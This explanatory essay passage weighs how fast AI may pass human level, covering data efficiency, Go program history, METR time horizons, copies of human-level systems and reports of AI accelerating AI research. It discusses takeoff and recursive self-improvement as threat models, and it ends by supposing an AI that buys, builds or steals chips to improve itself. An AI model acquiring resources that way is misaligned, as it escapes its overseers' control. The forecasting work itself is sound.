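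The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Any limit on how quickly something can learn to drive must therefore be far below two decades. The group concludes that self-driving cars took so long to develop because their software learned too little from each hour of driving. It expects data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills and, as with forecasting, sees no reason for it to stop at the human level. It makes the same argument about social knowledge, since some people advance social science mainly by reading history and talking to others.

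In his essay *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager learning to drive, even counting the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move. The teenager's example shows that such efficient learning is physically possible, at least for a brain shaped by evolution, but not how soon engineers will be able to match it.

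An inefficient learner can still be fast if it gathers experience in parallel. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. A learner that needed a thousand times as much experience would need 90 million hours, which a million cars could record in three months by driving an hour a day, and every car could then use what the whole fleet had learned. Carmakers can collect recordings of human driving on roughly this scale. But they can't safely let unproven software drive a million cars and learn from its mistakes, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

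Better learning also doesn't remove the need for testing. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident from the crash record alone that its cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, however few miles the software needed to learn. Near misses and a better understanding of the software could provide other evidence of safety, but regulators would have to accept it. The example of teenagers learning to drive is therefore a good reply to the claim that learning has a general speed limit, but a weaker reply to the claim that proving a system safe takes a long time.

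### How AI compares with people today

The gap between how much data people and AI systems learn from is easiest to measure in language. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, and that language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) put the ratio higher, at between 10,000 and 100,000. These estimates depend on which children and which models are compared, so the lower figure in the later paper is not evidence of progress.

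A language model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the raw ratio exaggerates the gap. A fairer test gives a machine only as much text as a child gets. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, even systems designed for such small amounts of data rarely match models trained on far more. Frank suggests that children may benefit from concepts they already have, from connecting words with what they see and hear, and from conversation with people who respond to them. If the last two matter most, some of the gap comes from the kind of data models receive rather than from how well they learn.

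The teenager's case also suggests comparing people with a machine that keeps what it has already learned and has to master something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. An AI enters an unfamiliar game-like environment, and the test compares how many actions it takes to solve it with how many people take when they are also seeing it for the first time. Thinking time between actions doesn't affect the score, so the benchmark separates experience from elapsed time, which AlphaZero's record does not. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published in March, gave the best AI score on an early version as about 13%, with people close to 100%. That score is old for such a fast-moving field. AI had already gone from almost nothing to 90.5% on the first ARC benchmark, which used puzzles that didn't require exploration.

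*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (November 2026) reports a more recent but much smaller comparison. Its AI agent improved as it watched more videos but remained less accurate than the human reference, which needed only a few videos and often just one. The study presents its human results as a rough reference, not an estimate of how people in general perform.

As of late 2026, AI learns much faster than people by the clock wherever computation is enough, but it usually needs far more data. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose claim about learning from less evidence was about minds much smarter than human, which nobody has built yet. That claim is still a prediction, and AlphaZero's success is not a reason to believe it. The AI researcher Albert Gu says in *More learning, less data* that the field has long known that AI needs more data than people do, but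 ignored the problem because adding more data worked so well. The gap may now narrow, because new sources of data are running out, which gives developers a stronger reason to work on it.

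## Whether AI would pass human level suddenly or gradually

Yudkowsky's timing claim in item 1 is modest. He says that nothing guarantees AI will pass human level slowly enough for people to react. He had made a much bolder prediction in his debate with Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. He expected a single AI to improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else, and to do so in weeks or hours rather than years or decades, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how the two men's predictions turned out. Evidence that the change will take two years would count against the bolder prediction, but it wouldn't refute item 1, because two years may still be too short for people to react.

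### Two meanings of continuity

People on both sides say that AI progress is continuous, but they mean different things. Some mean that ability lies on a scale where human level is not a special point. Genewein and colleagues base this view on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. A median person's score would be one point on this scale, which supports the claim that human level is not a ceiling.

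Others mean that progress follows trends over time, without discontinuities, which are jumps in performance far above what the earlier trend predicted. They use this to argue against sudden change. Neither idea implies the other. Even if AI will not stop at human level, it could pass that level quickly or slowly.

How long AI spends near human level depends on how wide the range of human ability is and how fast AI improves across it. If human level is not a special point, there is no particular reason to expect progress to slow there, so the rate of improvement as AI reaches human level is a reasonable first guess at the rate afterwards.

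### How fast Go programs improved

In his 2017 MIRI post, Yudkowsky used Go as an example of sudden progress. Within two years, he wrote, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so superhuman that hardly anyone bothered with the contest any more. He attributed this to better and simpler architecture, and pointed out that no program had needed to improve itself. He admitted that the pace had surprised him and that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

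Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to advance along visible trends, told Yudkowsky in September 2021 that he was overestimating the jump. Christiano measured progress in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker Go player often starts with. One stone makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur grade. By his account, programs had gained about a stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best of them played at 4 or 5 dan, the level of a strong amateur, in 2012. He said AlphaGo was another 4 or 5 stones stronger in October 2015, and he attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. That put AlphaGo within a stone or two of the best humans, roughly in line with the trend, and more computing power could close the remaining gap.

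Christiano granted that this left out AlphaGo Zero, which had gained about 8 more stones by 2017. He first thought that this put it five or six years ahead of the trend, but then he redid the calculation in Elo points. The old trend was about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He lowered his final guess to about ten years to account for better hardware and because ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences at the top.

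Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress in Go because, he said, someone looking back can always find a unit that makes history look smooth. He also thought that going from 5-dan amateur to top professional was an enormous advance for four years, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 played at 5 dan under ordinary conditions. Christiano answered that his graph of the trend predated AlphaGo and that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points.

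Public games between programs and people offer a partial check. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects games by leading programs against humans of known strength. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap and beat two of them, which suggests a strength of about 6 kyu, that of a middling club player. If Christiano is right that programs had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012, they had gained nine or ten stones since then, or only about two thirds of a stone a year. The site treats a top professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, which is another 4 or 5 stones stronger. At the old pace, programs would have needed six to eight years to gain those stones, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about four years after 2012.

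Programs reached the top human level in Go perhaps two to four years early. That lead is noticeable but much smaller than the ten years by which AlphaGo Zero was then ahead. Christiano was mostly right about how AI reached human level in Go, and Yudkowsky was right about how quickly AI then surpassed it.

These figures are rough. Three games are too few to determine a program's rating to within a grade or two, and the computer-go.info figures depend on the assumption that a stone is worth the same at every level. The programs also ran on very different machines, from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used in October 2015. The old trend was also uneven. From about 2000 to 2006, faster computers hardly helped Go programs, until a new form of tree search let them use the extra power.

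Christiano explained the jump by saying that few people had worked on Go, so a rich company could make rapid gains by taking it seriously. Where a lot of money is at stake, he expects others to have taken the easy gains already. He therefore expects AI that could transform the economy to come from a crowded field and stay close to that field's trend. Yudkowsky replied with the examples of the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and suggested that the decisive research might be something few people had been pursuing. Christiano agreed that his view depends on AGI coming from the mainstream. So far he looks right to expect that, since the most general AI systems are language models from some of the best-funded companies in the world.

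By the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than their examples suggest. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher taking part, pointed out that Yudkowsky allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for AI to go from below human level to above it, and that Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours. He argued that an AI able to make the leap that fast would come years after one that needed two years, so people would see it coming. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that the gap would be so long.

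### From beginner to champion

AlphaZero's training run crossed the whole range of human Go ability in about a day, but it started with an algorithm that researchers had taken decades to find. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, has estimated how long AI research as a whole took to cross the human range in different tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, and Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 for the video game StarCraft. The other figures below come from short summaries by AI Impacts (2020).

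| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years (1998 to 2018) |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Chess took about forty years, from the first complete programs in the late 1950s to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

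The end date for Go is more certain than the start date. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the later version would have won more than half. She had to rely on informed guesses for the early years because programs seldom played in human tournaments then.

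The long times partly reflect where the range begins. The range for Go starts with beginners, and few people who have studied Go for years are still beginners. By the figures above, programs took only about four of the thirty years to get from strong amateur to champion, the part of the range that corresponds to passing the experts. Image labelling took three years partly because its range runs only from people who haven't practised the labels to people who have.

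The list is also short, consists mostly of games, and covers fields where a few researchers built a separate program for each task. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast a general system with far more funding would surpass people. On Metaculus, AI forecasters went from well behind the professionals to nearly level with them in about a year.

### Whether gradual progress leaves time to react

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means the model has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the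 model itself takes.

METR (2026) reports that the longest time horizon in its original data doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace.

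Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the horizon kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, and 2,700 hours, well over a working year, by November 2028. It would grow by about 4.5% in a typical week, so the curve would show no sudden jump. But that growth would still be fast compared with lawmaking. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. In that much time, this trend would multiply the time horizon by about 2,000.

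The AI Futures Project makes the same point in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single decisive moment. The group agrees that there will be no discontinuity, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep. It compares the change to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it."

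Smooth growth can be faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but if AI sped up its own development, each doubling might take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Any number of doublings would then take less than 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months in total. Genewein and colleagues discuss this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, and expect shortages and other frictions to bend any real curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know where the bend would come.

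Smooth progress in ability can also have sudden effects. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations very well is almost worthless economically. The failure rate might fall steadily for years while every car still needed a driver, until it was low enough for companies to remove all the drivers at once.

### What the time horizon leaves out

Time horizons don't measure general intelligence, because METR's tasks mostly belong to one profession and the longest horizons come from tasks with answers that can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Epoch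 AI likewise found a recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

The measurements are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. For one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the error range was 2.3 times the central estimate. At the current pace, the horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months, so even an error that large would make little difference to the dates, as long as the trend is right.

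Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to drawing such curves at all. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI has units of equal size. Lewis argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A curve might be smooth on one measure and jagged on another, with no fact about which is right. Yudkowsky's complaint about stones was an example of this problem, although Go players at least have Elo ratings, which predict who will win. The objection weakens claims of a sudden jump as much as claims of steady progress.

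Records of real work provide a more direct challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would be only 18 months behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, people will have considerably more time than METR's chart suggests.

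### Many copies of a human-level system

People might also lose the time to react even if no single AI becomes much better than a person. Genewein and colleagues note that a computer can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and can run the copies faster than human thought. They think AI is unlikely to stall near human level if one counts groups of these copies as well as single systems.

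Their numbers come from the growth of computing. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gives growth of a little over 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. If all of this growth went into running more copies, a company with 1,000 copies of a human-level system would have 100 million five years later.

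They count a system as superintelligent only if it can outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. If 10,000 copies of an expert-level AI each thought ten times as fast as a person, together they could do 100,000 expert-years of thinking in one year.

Whether many copies of a human-level AI would amount to superintelligence depends on how well the work divides. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and in some tasks many less skilled workers can't match one who is more skilled. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Voting is a crude way to combine people's abilities, and copies of an AI could share what they learn far more fully. But a million copies of an average club player still could not play as well as AlphaZero.

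Genewein and colleagues also question whether building AGI would cause a single, sudden transformation. They think a series of transformations may be more likely, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another. People could then learn from earlier changes, which AlphaZero's human opponents had little chance to do. This would help less if each change came before people had dealt with the previous one.

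### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The case for very rapid change depends heavily on AI accelerating its own development, and the leading laboratories' evidence on this conflicts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

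Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI now helps researchers to design models, generate training data and find faults, but that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs by itself. AI could be helping with many steps while people still set the overall pace, or the benefit may have grown after Argon. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November doesn't settle the question, because a company can choose when to release its models.

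METR found a much larger effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

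The estimate changed some forecasts at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

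Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against treating this as proof of an intelligence explosion. AI may soon automate AI research, but progress may not keep speeding up indefinitely. It would do so only if better AI kept adding enough useful research labour, and that labour kept producing better AI even with a fixed number of chips. He thinks the doubling at Anthropic suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't stop the process immediately, though it could later.

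In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind of roughly human intelligence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges him quite wrong about this, because most of the progress since 2012 has depended on using ever more computing power. An AI that needs many more chips to improve can't go from human level to far beyond it overnight on a basement computer, because it has to buy, build or steal the chips. That takes time and is easier for people to notice than a change in its code.
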